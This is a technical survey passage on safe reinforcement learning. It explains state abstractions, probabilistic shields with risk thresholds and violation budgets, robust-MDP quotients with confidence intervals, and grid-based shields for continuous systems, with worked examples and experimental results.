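Walsh and colleagues propose an algorithm that finds relevant features using a sample of related environments. It applies an abstraction to each sample environment and keeps every feature that is relevant in at least one of them. They designed it to preserve good policies, not safety, and they point out that the chosen features may be insufficient if there are few samples or the new environment is unusual. The algorithm could easily miss a feature that matters only in rare environments, and those environments may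 be the dangerous ones that a shield has to handle.

### Six states reduced to three

The running example in *AlwaysSafe* has two variables, x and y, and six states s_xy. The variable x counts the steps. It is 0 at the start, 1 when the agent makes its decision and 2 at the end. From the start, either action leads to s₁₀ with probability p and to s₁₁ with probability 1 − p. In both of these states, action a has a cost of 1 and action b has a cost of 0. The reward for a is 1 in s₁₀ and 0 in s₁₁, while the reward for b is 0 in s₁₀ and 1 in s₁₁.

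Since y influences only the reward, it is not an ancestor of the cost. Dropping y reduces the six states to three, one for each value of x. An abstraction that also had to preserve rewards could not merge s₁₀ and s₁₁.

To maximize its expected reward, however, the agent has to distinguish s₁₀ from s₁₁. In s₁₁ it should always choose b, which has no cost and brings a reward. In s₁₀ only a brings a reward, but the expected cost p · π(a | s₁₀) must not exceed ĉ, where π(a | s₁₀) is the probability of choosing a there. The optimal probability is therefore ĉ/p. With p = 0.9 and ĉ = 0.1, the values in the paper's experiment, the agent chooses a on one in nine visits to s₁₀ and has an expected reward of 0.2. A policy that depends only on x must choose a with the same probability in both states. That probability can be at most 0.1, which gives an expected reward of 0.18.

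### Learning without exceeding the bound

AlwaysSafe combines the two kinds of policy. The algorithm is given the abstract model, including its costs and transition probabilities, but must learn the rewards and the other transitions. Before each episode, it estimates these from experience, with a margin of error. It then solves a linear program to find the policy with the highest reward under optimistic assumptions, subject to a limit of ĉ on the policy's expected cost in the abstract model.

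The solution provides two policies. The *abstract policy* uses only the labels and is safe from the first episode, however little the agent knows about the remaining transitions. The *ground policy* uses the full state and can become optimal, but it may exceed the bound while the agent is learning.

The six-state example shows why. Suppose the agent knows only that p lies between 0.8 and 1. The optimistic assumption is p = 0.8, so the ground policy chooses a in s₁₀ with probability 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. Since p is actually 0.9, the expected cost is 0.1125, which is over the bound. Although s₁₀ and s₁₁ meet the condition for sharing a label, the ground policy acts differently in the two states, so its cost again depends on the weights, which are how often each state occurs.

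Simão and colleagues propose two safeguards. The simpler one calculates the highest expected cost the ground policy could have within the margin of error, and uses the abstract policy if that cost exceeds ĉ. In the example, the highest cost is 0.125, for p = 1, so the agent would use the abstract policy. If the optimal policy's expected cost is close to the bound, even a small margin of error can prevent the agent from using the ground policy.

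The second safeguard tightens the bound until the ground policy passes the test. It solves the linear program with βĉ in place of ĉ, starting at β = 1. If the highest possible cost V is above ĉ, it reduces β by α(V − ĉ)/ĉ, where α is a fixed step size, and solves the program again. With α = 0.5, the first reduction in the example is 0.5 × 0.25, which brings β to 0.875. Further rounds lower the probability of choosing a in s₁₀ to about 0.1. The agent still always chooses b in s₁₁, so its expected reward is about 0.19, more than the abstract policy earns. If the bound becomes too tight for the linear program to have a solution, the algorithm uses the abstract policy instead.

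For both safeguards, Simão and colleagues prove that the expected cost stays within the bound throughout learning with probability at least 1 − δ. The δ accounts for the chance that the true transition probabilities lie outside the margin of error. This exception does not apply to the abstract policy, because its cost depends only on the abstract model.

AlwaysSafe calculates a whole policy before each episode instead of checking actions one by one, so it is not a shield in the strict sense. It also limits the expected cost, which means the cost of a single episode may exceed ĉ. The condition for merging states doesn't depend on this choice and is just as useful for a shield that uses the probability of a violation.

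### What the experiments found

Simão and colleagues compared their algorithm with OptCMDP, an earlier method that is optimistic about both costs and rewards and has no abstract model. They averaged the results over 100 runs in each of three small environments.

The first environment has three states, and the agent can either stay put or move on. Moving on has a cost of 1 and a reward equal to the number of the current state, while staying put has no cost or reward. An episode has six steps, and the cost bound is 3. The cost depends only on the action, so all three states share one label. OptCMDP earned more than the best safe policy, but only by exceeding the bound. All versions of AlwaysSafe stayed within the bound, but only the version that tightens it reached the optimal reward. The others ended with a worse policy, which suggests that their ground policies never passed the test.

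In the second, the six-state example, the researchers also tested the ground policy without a safeguard, and it exceeded the bound. With the simple test, the agent always used the abstract policy. When they fixed the internal bound at 90 percent of ĉ, the agent switched to the ground policy after about 500 episodes but did not reach the optimal reward. Again, only the version that adjusts the bound step by step was both safe and optimal in the end.

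In the third environment, an agent had to cross a four-by-six grid without falling off a cliff. Cells next to the cliff had a cost of 2, cells one row further away had a cost of 1, and the average cost per episode could not exceed 2. The best safe policy chooses with equal probability between a 9-move route with a total cost of 4 and an 11-move route with no cost. Its average cost is exactly 2, but half of its episodes have twice that cost. OptCMDP exceeded the bound for hundreds of episodes, while AlwaysSafe never did and also lost less reward during learning.

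The cliff experiment provides little evidence about the benefit of abstraction. The cost depends on both coordinates, so the ancestor rule removes nothing and the "abstract" model is the full transition model. AlwaysSafe had this model from the start, whereas OptCMDP had to learn it.

Simão and colleagues state in their supplementary material that their experiments used smaller margins of error than the theory requires, and that these margins do not depend on δ. The guarantee of 1 − δ therefore doesn't formally apply to the tests of the two safeguards, even though the policies stayed within the bound.

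The method mainly requires an exact abstract model. Simão and colleagues expect the method to remain useful when the model is only partly known, but their proofs do not cover that case. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) also requires safety in every training episode of a CMDP, but it assumes instead that the agent doesn't know the dynamics and does know limits on how fast the dynamics, rewards and costs can change between nearby states.

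## When does a probability proved on abstract states hold for the real process?

If states with the same label lead to each next label with the same probability, the abstract model predicts each step correctly. But a safety specification covers the whole run, so a shield that tolerates some risk must also control how risk accumulates over many steps. Even a shield that observes the full state has this problem, so it is easiest to solve the full-state case first and then reintroduce the labels.

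### Comparing each action with the safest one

The Pac-Man shield blocks actions that are much riskier than the safest one available. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) doesn't use a fixed limit on risk because a random environment can have states where every action is dangerous, and a fixed limit could block them all.

Let r(a) be the risk of action a, and let r* be the lowest risk of any action in the same state. Jansen and colleagues allow a if

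δ · r(a) ≤ r*,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1, only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield allows everything. The safest action always passes the test, so the agent is never left without a move. In Pac-Man, r(a) covers only the next ten steps.

The rule becomes very strict when a riskless action exists. At (2, 3) on the slippery floor, the robot can go north, south or west without risk, so r* = 0. The shield then blocks east for every positive δ, and would do so even if its risk were one in a million. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Macák et al., 2026) reports the same effect in experiments. A riskless policy existed in all the test models, and the relative threshold never allowed a risky choice, whatever the value of δ.

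### How permitted risks add up

The relative threshold can allow too much risk where no riskless action exists. An example by Heck and colleagues has three states in a row. In each of the first two, the agent chooses between a harmless action and one that causes an accident with probability 0.1. The third state has only one action, which also causes an accident with probability 0.1.

The safest policy therefore has a risk of 0.1. Taking the risky action in the first state and playing safe afterwards raises this to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. That is less than twice the minimum, so a shield with δ = 0.5 allows it. The shield also allows the risky action in the second state, where the comparison is again 0.19 against 0.1. An agent that takes both risky actions has an accident with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. With 20 such choices instead of two, the probability would be about 0.89, although each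 comparison would still be 0.19 against 0.1.

A fixed limit has the same weakness. Suppose the shield allows any action with a risk of at most 0.1. The robot can then go east from (2, 3), return if it survives, and go east again. Each attempt has a risk of 0.1, so the shield allows every attempt, but the probability that the robot falls into the pit within seven attempts is 52 percent.

### What no shield can do

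One might hope for a cleverer rule that bounds the total risk and blocks nothing unnecessarily. Heck and colleagues prove that there is none, at least for shields of the usual form. In their framework, a shield receives the history so far and the agent's next choice, which may be a probability distribution over actions, and returns the choice to carry out. They ask for two properties:

- Whatever policy the agent follows, the shielded policy violates the specification with probability at most ν.
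- If the agent's policy already stays within ν, the shield never changes it.

The game-based shield has both properties when ν = 0. For every ν strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues construct a five-state MDP in which no shield has both.

In their proof, ν = 0.5 and the agent reaches state s₁ or state s₂ with equal probability. Each state has a harmless action and a dangerous one that always leads to an accident. A policy that chooses the dangerous action in only one state, either s₁ or s₂, has a total risk of 0.5, which is acceptable, but a policy that chooses it in both has a risk of 1.

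When the agent arrives in s₁ and proposes the dangerous action, the history does not include what it would have done in s₂. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with an acceptable policy. If the shield allows the action, it has to block the dangerous action in s₂, which interferes with the other acceptable policy.

A shield therefore has to give up either guaranteed safety or some of the agent's freedom to act. Heck and colleagues describe an *optimistic shield*, which assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on the branches that chance did not take. It adds up the extra risk of each choice, weighted by the probability of reaching that point, and intervenes when the sum exceeds the available margin. In the example, the sum is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in either state, so the optimistic shield allows both dangerous actions and the total risk is 1. A *pessimistic shield*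 assumes the worst about the other branches. It is safe, but in the experiments it was overly conservative.

The *saturated shields* lie between these. They are safe, but allowing any further policy would make them unsafe. There are usually many of them. In the example, for any number p between 0 and 1, one saturated shield allows the dangerous action with probability up to p in s₁ and up to 1 − p in s₂.

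Heck and colleagues approximate a saturated shield from logged behaviour. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through the recorded choices one by one, adding each choice if the worst policy the enlarged shield would allow still stays within the limit. The order matters, because an unimportant choice added early can use up the margin for a useful one. The shield can also grow while the agent is running, but only between episodes. If it grew during an episode, it could start each run from the same harmless shield, then admit the dangerous action in s₁ on a run that reaches s₁ and the dangerous action in s₂ on a run that reaches s₂.

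The experiments used four models with three kinds of agent. In a power management task, an agent that optimized only for reward violated the specification with probability 0.479. With the limit at 0.01, a threshold on the difference between an action's risk and the minimum risk left this probability unchanged. The shield that grew between episodes reduced it to 0.010 and still allowed 79 percent of the agent's choices. In the larger of two drone models, with a limit of 0.2, this shield allowed 73 percent of the choices, compared with 16 percent for a shield that tolerated no avoidable risk.

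All these shields require the full MDP. Heck and colleagues leave to future work shields that use only a safety-relevant quotient (a model of the labels). They expect the guarantees for such shields to need careful treatment.

### A budget that the agent carries along

The impossibility proof depends on the shield not knowing what the agent would do in the other branch. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by making the agent commit itself in advance. Their shield adds a number to the state, the *violation budget* b, which is the probability of a violation that the agent may still incur from here on. At the start, b equals the overall limit p. With each action, the agent also announces a budget v(s′) for every possible next state s′. The shield imposes two conditions:

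- The expected next budget must not exceed the current one: Σ P(s, a, s′) · v(s′) ≤ b. If the agent randomizes between actions, the condition applies to the average over them.
- No next budget may be lower than β(s′), an upper bound on the risk that remains in s′ even under the safest policy.

In the example with s₁ and s₂, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5. It can assign 1 to s₁ and 0 to s₂, or the reverse, since both assignments average 0.5. Either acceptable policy is therefore possible, but a policy that is dangerous in both states would need an average of 1. This does not contradict the theorem by Heck and colleagues, because the agent now gives the shield information that their framework does not include.

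The budget also stops the robot's repeated attempts. Let the overall limit be 0.19. A robot in a pit has violated the specification, so β is 1 there and the pit always requires a budget of 1. For the move east from (2, 3), the first condition becomes

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × v(3, 3) ≤ 0.19,

so a surviving robot has at most 0.1 left. It can go back and try once more, which uses up the rest. After that its budget is 0 and the shield allows only riskless moves. The total risk of the two attempts is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, exactly the limit.

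Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall prove that every policy that chooses its actions from the state and the budget stays within the limit p. If β is exact, the best of these policies is also the best safe policy for the original MDP. If β is only an upper bound, the return approaches the optimum as β becomes more precise, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below p. Standard value iteration, which computes β by repeated updates starting from zero, approaches the true risk from below, so stopping it early would give the agent too much freedom. The researchers therefore use interval iteration, a variant that also provides an upper bound.

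The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in all six test environments, with limits between 0.001 and 0.05. Two constrained learning methods, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, also appeared to learn to respect the limit, but neither found a good policy in every environment. The shielded agent usually learned a little more slowly than an unshielded one, and much more slowly when the shortest route crossed lava.

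The Pac-Man shield used an abstraction that left out the coins but still had more than 100,000 states. The 2025 paper describes this step to labels as straightforward, but its theorems cover only the full MDP.

### What merged states must have in common

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in June 2026, supplies the missing proof and drops the assumption that the probabilities are known. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues work with robust MDPs, in which each state s and action a has a set 𝒫(s, a) of possible distributions over next states. They treat the uncertainty as a game in which an adversary picks a distribution from the set after each action. A policy is safe only if its risk is at most p against every adversary.

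Their observation function α: S → Ξ allows infinitely many concrete states but only finitely many labels. Besides the agreement on propositions and available actions described earlier, a valid abstraction requires every action to give states with the same label the same set of distributions over next labels. In symbols, α(s) = α(s′) must imply

{μ ∘ α⁻¹ : μ ∈ 𝒫(s, a)} = {μ ∘ α⁻¹ : μ ∈ 𝒫(s′, a)},

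where μ ∘ α⁻¹ is the distribution over labels that results from the distribution μ over states. The abstract model, called the quotient, has the labels as its states and these shared sets as its transitions. When each set contains a single distribution, the condition reduces to equal probabilities for each next label, as in AlwaysSafe.

A coarse label can become valid when the sets are larger. For the robot with heavy parcels, the cell alone is not a valid label for the true MDP. But it is valid for a robust MDP in which going east from (2, 3) can lead into the pit with any probability from 0 to 0.2, whether the robot is loaded or empty. The true process corresponds to one particular adversary in this model. The drawback is that the shield must treat an empty robot like a loaded one.

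### The budget rule for labels

The shield first needs the bound β for each label. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues define it with the robust Bellman operator ℬ. For a label ξ at which a violation has occurred, (ℬβ)(ξ) = 1. For every other label,

(ℬβ)(ξ) = min over a of max over μ of Σ μ(ξ′) · β(ξ′),

where μ ranges over the quotient's set for ξ and a. The agent picks the action that minimizes the risk, and the adversary picks the distribution that maximizes it. Any function β with ℬβ ≤ β everywhere is an upper bound on the risk that remains under the agent's best policy and the worst adversary. If the specification has memory, β and the budgets also depend on the state of its automaton.

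The budget rule changes in the same way. A choice of action a and next budgets v costs

max over μ of Σ μ(ξ′) · v(ξ′),

and the average cost of the agent's randomized choice must not exceed the current budget b. Suppose the designer knows only that going east from (2, 3) leads into the pit with a probability between 0.05 and 0.15. With a limit of 0.19, the rule requires 0.15 + 0.85 × v(3, 3) ≤ 0.19, so a surviving robot has a budget of at most 0.047. That is not enough for a certain second attempt, but the robot may make one with probability 0.047/0.15, or about 0.31.

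### Why a valid abstraction is enough for safety

According to Theorem 1, this shield always leaves the agent a permitted choice, and every policy that obeys it satisfies the specification with probability at least 1 − p on the concrete process. Both guarantees require only that the abstraction is valid and that β is at most p at the start.

The proof follows the budget, which starts at p, through a run. At each step, the process is in some concrete state s with label ξ. Because the abstraction is valid, the distribution of the next label belongs to the quotient's set for ξ, whichever concrete state s is. The shield has already taken the maximum over that set, so the expected next budget is at most the current one. If a violation occurs, the budget is 1 from then on, since β is 1 there and no budget may be lower than β.

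If we stop the run at the first violation, or after n steps if there has been none, the expected budget at that point is still at most p. The budget is 1 at a violation and never negative, so its expected value is at least the probability of a violation within n steps. That probability is therefore at most p for every n, and so the probability of ever violating the specification is also at most p.

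Nothing in this argument depends on how often each concrete state occurs behind its label, so the guarantee holds while the agent learns.

### Why a safe shield can still cost half the reward

A shield can be sound and still exclude the best safe policy. Suppose the process first moves to concrete state x or y with equal probability, and both states have the same label. Action a has a risk of 0.2 in both states. It gives a reward of 1 in x and 0 in y. The agent can also wait, which has no risk and no reward. The risk limit is p = 0.1.

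The best safe policy takes a in x and waits in y. Its total risk is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, exactly the limit, and its expected reward is 0.5.

The shield does not permit this policy. Since x and y share a label, the agent arrives in both with the same budget, which is at most 0.1 on average. Taking a with certainty requires a budget of 0.2, so in either state the agent may take it with probability at most 0.5. An agent that distinguishes x from y still waits in y, and earns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Its total risk is 0.05, because it can't transfer the unused budget from y to x.

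| | Probability of a in x | Probability of a in y | Total risk | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best safe policy | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Best policy under the shield | 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

This strictness is justified because the quotient does not record that x and y are equally likely. If x occurred nine times out of ten, the quotient would be the same, but always taking a in x would have a total risk of 0.18. With separate labels for x and y, the agent could assign a budget of 0.2 to x and 0 to y, and the shield would permit the best policy.

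The loss can be much larger than half. If ten equally likely states share the label, action a always causes an accident in all of them, and only one offers the reward, then the best safe policy earns 0.1 and the shielded agent earns 0.01.

Theorem 2 therefore adds a condition that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call *conditional determinism*: every sequence of labels and actions that can occur must correspond to exactly one sequence of concrete states. A policy that uses the full state then has no information beyond what follows from the labels and actions so far, so the agent can set its budgets accordingly. In the example, the condition fails at the first step because the same label can mean x or y.

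Many abstractions that drop a feature satisfy this condition. In the original robot example, the labels omit the parcels, but the robot's path determines which ones it has collected. Pac-Man's path likewise determines which coins he has collected. The condition fails when the omitted feature changes at random.

Under this condition, and if β is strictly below p at the start, the shield permits a policy that is almost as good as any safe policy. Let d be the largest difference between β and the exact worst-case risk, and let β₀ be the value of β at the start. If the total reward of a run always lies between −B and B, the loss is at most 2Bε, where

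ε = d / (d + p − β₀).

For p = 0.1, β₀ = 0 and d = 0.001, ε is about 0.01, so the loss is at most 2 percent of B. If β is exact, the loss is zero. For discounted rewards of at most Z per step, the corresponding bound is 2Zε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.

### Intervals instead of estimates

Usually someone has to estimate the probabilities from data. For Pac-Man, Jansen and colleagues observed how often a ghost took each corridor given the player's relative position, such as near or far and north or south, and used these frequencies as probabilities. A frequency is a *point estimate*, a single number with no margin of error, and it can be badly wrong when data is scarce. If the robot goes east from (2, 3) ten times, there is a 35 percent chance that it never falls into the pit. In that case the estimated risk is 0, and a shield based on it would let the robot go east without limit.

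Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson intervals to estimate transition probabilities. Suppose k of N samples of an action led to a certain next state. For a chosen error probability τ, the interval runs from the τ/2 quantile of the beta distribution Beta(k, N − k + 1) to the 1 − τ/2 quantile of Beta(k + 1, N − k). If k = 0, the lower end is 0, and if k = N, the upper end is 1. The interval contains the true probability with confidence at least 1 − τ, for any sample size. The robust MDP's uncertainty set consists of all distributions that fit these intervals.

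The shield needs every interval to be correct at once. With ψ transitions, the overall confidence is at least 1 − ψτ, so τ must be small. For the robot's 25 cells and four actions there are 25 × 25 × 4 = 2,500 conceivable transitions, and an overall confidence of 0.95 requires τ = 0.05/2,500 = 0.00002. For a transition that never occurred in the data, the upper end of the interval is 1 − (τ/2)^(1/N):

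| Samples of the action | Highest probability of a transition that never occurred |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 0.0012 |

The upper end of the interval for an unobserved transition never reaches zero. If the model allows a jump into the pit from every cell, then over an unlimited run the adversary can make the robot eventually fall with probability 1, and no shield exists. The method therefore requires knowing either which transitions are possible or a minimum probability p_min for every transition that can occur. If p_min is known, unobserved transitions can be ruled out once the lower ends of the intervals for the observed next states add up to more than 1 − p_min, because any other transition would have a probability below p_min.

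### From the learned model to the true process

Theorem 3 transfers the safety guarantee to an MDP with unknown probabilities. If the true probabilities of the next labels lie in the learned sets, every policy that obeys the shield satisfies the specification on the true MDP with probability at least 1 − p. So if the intervals have an overall confidence of 0.95, the guarantee does too.

The proof constructs a robust MDP on the concrete states. The adversary chooses the probability of each next label from the learned sets, while the concrete states with that label keep their true relative probabilities. The quotient of this robust MDP is the learned model, and one particular adversary produces the true MDP, so Theorem 1 applies.

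The theorem assumes that the labels are a valid abstraction of the true MDP. More data cannot make up for an invalid abstraction, because Clopper–Pearson intervals account only for sampling error and not for features that the labels leave out. If the parcels are heavy, the label records only the cell, and the robot was empty in 90 percent of the samples, the interval for the probability of falling after a move east from (2, 3) narrows around the average of 0.02 as samples are added. With few samples, the interval might be wide enough to include the loaded robot's probability of 0.2, but with more data it excludes that value.

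Theorem 4 bounds the loss of reward and again requires conditional determinism. It adds a term for the imprecision of the learned model to the error from β. Let η be the largest distance between the true distribution over next labels and any distribution in the learned sets. Let H be an upper bound on the expected number of steps until either a violation has occurred or none is possible any more. A policy that is safe on the true MDP may exceed the limit in the learned model, but by at most ηH. To compensate, the agent can decide at the start, with a small probability, to follow a more cautious policy whose risk stays below the limit by a margin κ. The necessary probability is

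ηH / (κ + ηH),

and this is the additional term in ε.

With κ = 0.05 and H = 100, an error of η = 0.0001 gives a term of 0.17. An error of η = 0.01 gives 0.95 and a bound of 1.9B, which is almost useless because the returns of two policies never differ by more than 2B. The paper's general formula for H weakens the bound further, because it grows exponentially with the number of states. For ten combinations of concrete and automaton states and a smallest transition probability of 0.1, it gives 10¹¹ steps. The theorem shows that the loss disappears as the data grows, but it helps little in deciding how much data to collect. A second version for discounted rewards avoids H by comparing the models over a limited number of steps.

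### What the experiments found

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shields in three environments with two variants each. In media streaming, the agent keeps a data buffer from running empty. In the colour bomb gridworld, it looks for coloured goal areas on a floor with bombs. In Pac-Man, it collects coins while a ghost chases it.

| Environment | Safety specification | Required probability |
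|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | at most 50 fast downloads in 100 steps | 0.5 |
| Media streaming, variant | danger level never above 20 | 0.5 |
| Colour bomb | never on a bomb | 0.5 |
| Colour bomb, variant | after a bomb, two steps in a row with a medic, starting within ten steps | 0.99 |
| Pac-Man | never caught | 0.95 |
| Pac-Man, slippery | never caught | 0.5 |

The Pac-Man maze has 28 free cells, so coins can be arranged in up to 2²⁸ ways for each position of the player and the ghost. Without the coins, 4,624 abstract states remain. In the media streaming variant, leaving out the buffer level reduces 44,440 states to 2,222.

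The researchers drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action from a simulator and set the overall confidence to 0.95. They compared four shields: one used the true probabilities, one used point estimates, and two used intervals. Of the two interval shields, one was given the possible transitions in advance and the other was given only p_min.

The shields with intervals met the required probability in every environment. The shield with point estimates often earned high rewards but frequently fell short of the required safety when it had a small or moderate number of samples. With little data, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the requirement, for example in slippery Pac-Man. With somewhat more data, a shield was possible but very cautious, with safety well above the requirement and low rewards. As the number of samples grew, the rewards approached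 those of the shield with the true probabilities.

The measured safety levels are rough because each is an average over three random seeds, with 15 episodes per seed. That is enough to expose a shield that fails often, but not to confirm a requirement of 0.99. A policy with three times the permitted risk would complete all 45 episodes without a violation about one time in four. The main evidence that the interval shields are safe is therefore the proof, while the experiments show that point estimates fail in practice.

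The experiments include a media streaming variant in which the buffer level changes at random and cannot be determined from the danger level. Conditional determinism fails there, so Theorem 4 gives no bound on the loss in reward, although the safety guarantee still applies.

The implementation also simplifies the choice of budgets. It raises β by the same amount for every next label, as far as the budget rule permits, instead of letting the agent distribute its budget freely. In the example with s₁ and s₂, both states would receive a budget of 0.5, so the agent could no longer choose the dangerous action with certainty in one and avoid it in the other. This simplification is safe, but it excludes some of the policies that the optimality theorems rely on.

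## How are continuous states divided into finitely many labels?

The robot's floor is already divided into cells, but most physical systems have several continuous variables, such as position and speed. The usual observation function for these systems is a grid, which divides the state space into boxes of equal size, called cells, and maps each state to the cell that contains it. The water tank's one-litre intervals are a one-dimensional grid.

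The shield then comes from the same kind of safety game as before, with cells as labels. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023), cell C leads to cell C′ under action a if some state in C can move to some state in C′ before the agent's next decision. As with the water tank, the algorithm starts with the cells that contain only safe states and discards cells until the agent can stay within the rest. The shield allows the actions that cannot lead out of these remaining cells.

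If the transitions are correct, the shield is sound for the continuous system, because the algorithm has considered every state in the cell, including the system's actual state. The guarantee covers the moments when the agent acts, but not necessarily the time between them.

### A cart that must brake before a wall

A cart rolls towards a wall. Its distance d from the wall is less than 20 metres and its speed v is less than 4 metres per second. Each second, the agent either coasts, which keeps the speed, or brakes, which lowers it by 1 m/s but not below zero. The cart then moves at its new speed v′ for that second, so its new distance is d′ = d − v′. If d′ is negative, the cart has crashed.

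Take cells that are 1 metre long and 1 m/s wide, which makes 80 cells. A cart slower than 1 m/s stops as soon as it brakes, so braking is safe at any distance. Between 1 and 2 m/s, a braking cart rolls less than 1 metre and is then slow enough to stop, so it needs a distance of at least 1 metre. Between 2 and 3 m/s, it rolls up to 2 metres and must still have 1 metre left, so it needs 3. The same reasoning gives the distances for coasting:

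| Speed (m/s) | Braking allowed from | Coasting allowed from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 m | 1 m |
| 1 to 2 | 1 m | 3 m |
| 2 to 3 | 3 m | 6 m |
| 3 to 4 | 6 m | 10 m |

The grid makes the shield somewhat too cautious. A cart at 0.5 metres and 1.2 m/s could stop in time, since it would roll only 0.2 metres after it starts braking. But it shares a cell with a cart at 0.1 metres and 1.9 m/s, which would crash, so the algorithm discards the cell.

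If the speed cells are twice as wide, from 0 to 2 and from 2 to 4 m/s, a cart in the slower row may be up to 1 metre closer to the wall after braking and still be in the slower row. The cart may crash from the cell next to the wall, so the algorithm discards that cell. It then discards the next cell, which can lead to the first, and after 20 rounds it has discarded the whole row. It also discards the faster row, because braking can lead from there into the slower one.

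This result is still sound, since a shield that allows no actions allows no dangerous ones, but it is useless. A cart that slows from 1.9 to 0.9 m/s keeps the same speed label, so in the abstract model it can brake forever without stopping. Shortening the distance cells, even to one centimetre, would not help. The speed cells must be no wider than the speed the cart loses by braking once.

A shield can also infer speed from successive positions. Cano and colleagues do this for a car on a road between two walls, using labels that contain only positions. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. So for a car with limits on both speed and acceleration, they first solve the game for the speed limit and discard the histories it rules out, then consider acceleration.

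### Which cells can an action reach?

For the cart, simple arithmetic gives the reachable cells exactly. For systems that combine differential equations with sudden jumps, finding the reachable cells is undecidable in general. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a bouncing ball. Its state is its height and velocity, and it loses a random share of its speed at each bounce. A player must keep the ball from ever coming to rest, and every 0.1 seconds may hit it downwards if it is at least 4 metres up.

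One solution is to compute a set that is guaranteed to contain all reachable states. Any error then adds transitions that cannot occur, which makes the shield more cautious but keeps it sound. For the ball, this computation took 41 hours with the reachability tool JuliaReach. A coarser time step reduced this to 24.5 hours, but the result was so cautious that it classified the initial state as unsafe.

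Sampling is faster. Brorholt and colleagues choose n evenly spaced values of each variable in a cell, simulate the system from every combination and record the cells where it ends up. With n = 4, this took 19 minutes on the same grid. But sampling can miss transitions, which can make a dangerous action look safe. The proof of soundness no longer applies, so they tested the shields on an agent that acted at random for a million episodes. On a grid with cells twice as wide, they found an unsafe run with n = 2 but none with n = 4, 8 or 16.

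If a million episodes pass without an accident, the probability of an accident is below about five in a million per episode, with 99 percent confidence. This bound applies only to the tested agent, whereas a sound shield protects every agent. A trained agent that spends more time near the edge of the safe region might encounter a missed transition more often.

An experiment with a voltage converter shows that such tests can also miss a faulty abstraction. With n = 2 on the coarsest grid, the method produced a shield, and no unsafe run occurred. With n = 3, it found more transitions and classified the initial state as unsafe, so the first shield existed only because sampling had not found some transitions.

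*UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) turned the method into an automatic tool. The tool determines exactly which cells violate the specification when the violation is a discrete condition, such as the ball being in the state "stopped". For continuous conditions it uses sampling, as it does for transitions. The 2023 method treated random effects systematically, for instance by assuming the greatest loss of speed at a bounce. The new tool instead draws a chosen number of random outcomes from the simulator, which works for more models but can miss rare cases.

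Two settings of the tool also affect soundness:

- The user can omit a variable from the grid. The tool then gives it its initial value in every simulation, so the shield can be unsound if the variable matters for safety.
- A grid has to end somewhere, and the user can declare everything beyond its edge safe. This works like the paradise state in the earlier game, because the shield no longer protects the system once it has left the grid.

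The grid for the ball had 1,430,000 cells, but many neighbouring cells allow the same actions. Merging them reduced the shield to 2,972 regions without changing which actions it allows. The smaller shield is easier to store on a small device, but the tool still has to compute the full grid first.

### Coordinates that fit the grid

A grid with 100 intervals per variable has 10,000 cells for two variables and a trillion for six. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of cells by changing the coordinates before drawing the grid.

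In one introductory example, a point circles the origin of a plane, with a disc-shaped obstacle in the middle. The point stays at the same distance from the origin, so it is safe if it starts outside the disc. However, on a square grid with 16 cells, the algorithm discards every cell, because square cells fit the disc badly and each remaining cell contains some state that moves into a discarded one. In polar coordinates, the state is an angle and a radius, so the edge of the disc is a straight line and the point moves parallel to it. The algorithm then discards only the cells that overlap the obstacle.

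In general, a map f takes each state in the original space S to a point in a new space T, and the grid divides T. To find out where action a leads from a point t, the method goes back to S, applies the known dynamics δ_S there and returns to T:

δ_T(t, a) = f(δ_S(f⁻¹(t), a)).

Here, f⁻¹(t) is the set of all original states that f maps to t. The rest of the algorithm is unchanged. At runtime, the shield computes f(s) for the current state s and looks up the allowed actions for the cell that contains f(s). The observation function therefore applies f and then maps the result to a grid cell. The agent can keep using the original coordinates.

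Theorem 1 of the paper transfers the shield from T to S. Let X be the set of original states that f maps into the remaining cells. If s is in X and the shield allows a, then s belongs to the preimage of f(s), so the computation included every possible successor s′ of s. Because the shield allows a, f(s′) lies in a remaining cell, so s′ is also in X. The system therefore never leaves X.

The theorem sets no conditions on f. If f maps several states to the same point, the method includes the successors of all of them, which can only make the shield more cautious. If a point has no preimage, it has no successors, which is harmless.

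The proof shows only that the system stays in X. For X to be safe, f must not map a safe and an unsafe state to the same point. Suppose a cart's state is its distance d from a wall, where a negative d means that it has crashed, and f(d) = d². Then f maps both 1 and −1 to 1. The algorithm starts with the cells that lie within the image of the safe states, so it would count this point as safe, and X would include the crashed cart. An injective f, which maps different states to different points, avoids the problem. Brorholt and colleagues recommend injective maps, although their reason is precision. For other maps, it is enough to start with only the cells whose whole preimage is safe. This is the earlier requirement that states with the same label agree on the specification's propositions.

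### What the new coordinates saved

The researchers tested their method on three systems. For a satellite that had to avoid several obstacles and stay within a given radius, they again used polar coordinates. For a bouncing ball, they kept the velocity v but replaced the height p with the mechanical energy per kilogram, 9.81p + v²/2, which stays constant while the ball is in free flight. Using energy and height did not work because they do not show whether the ball is rising or falling, so the algorithm discarded every cell.

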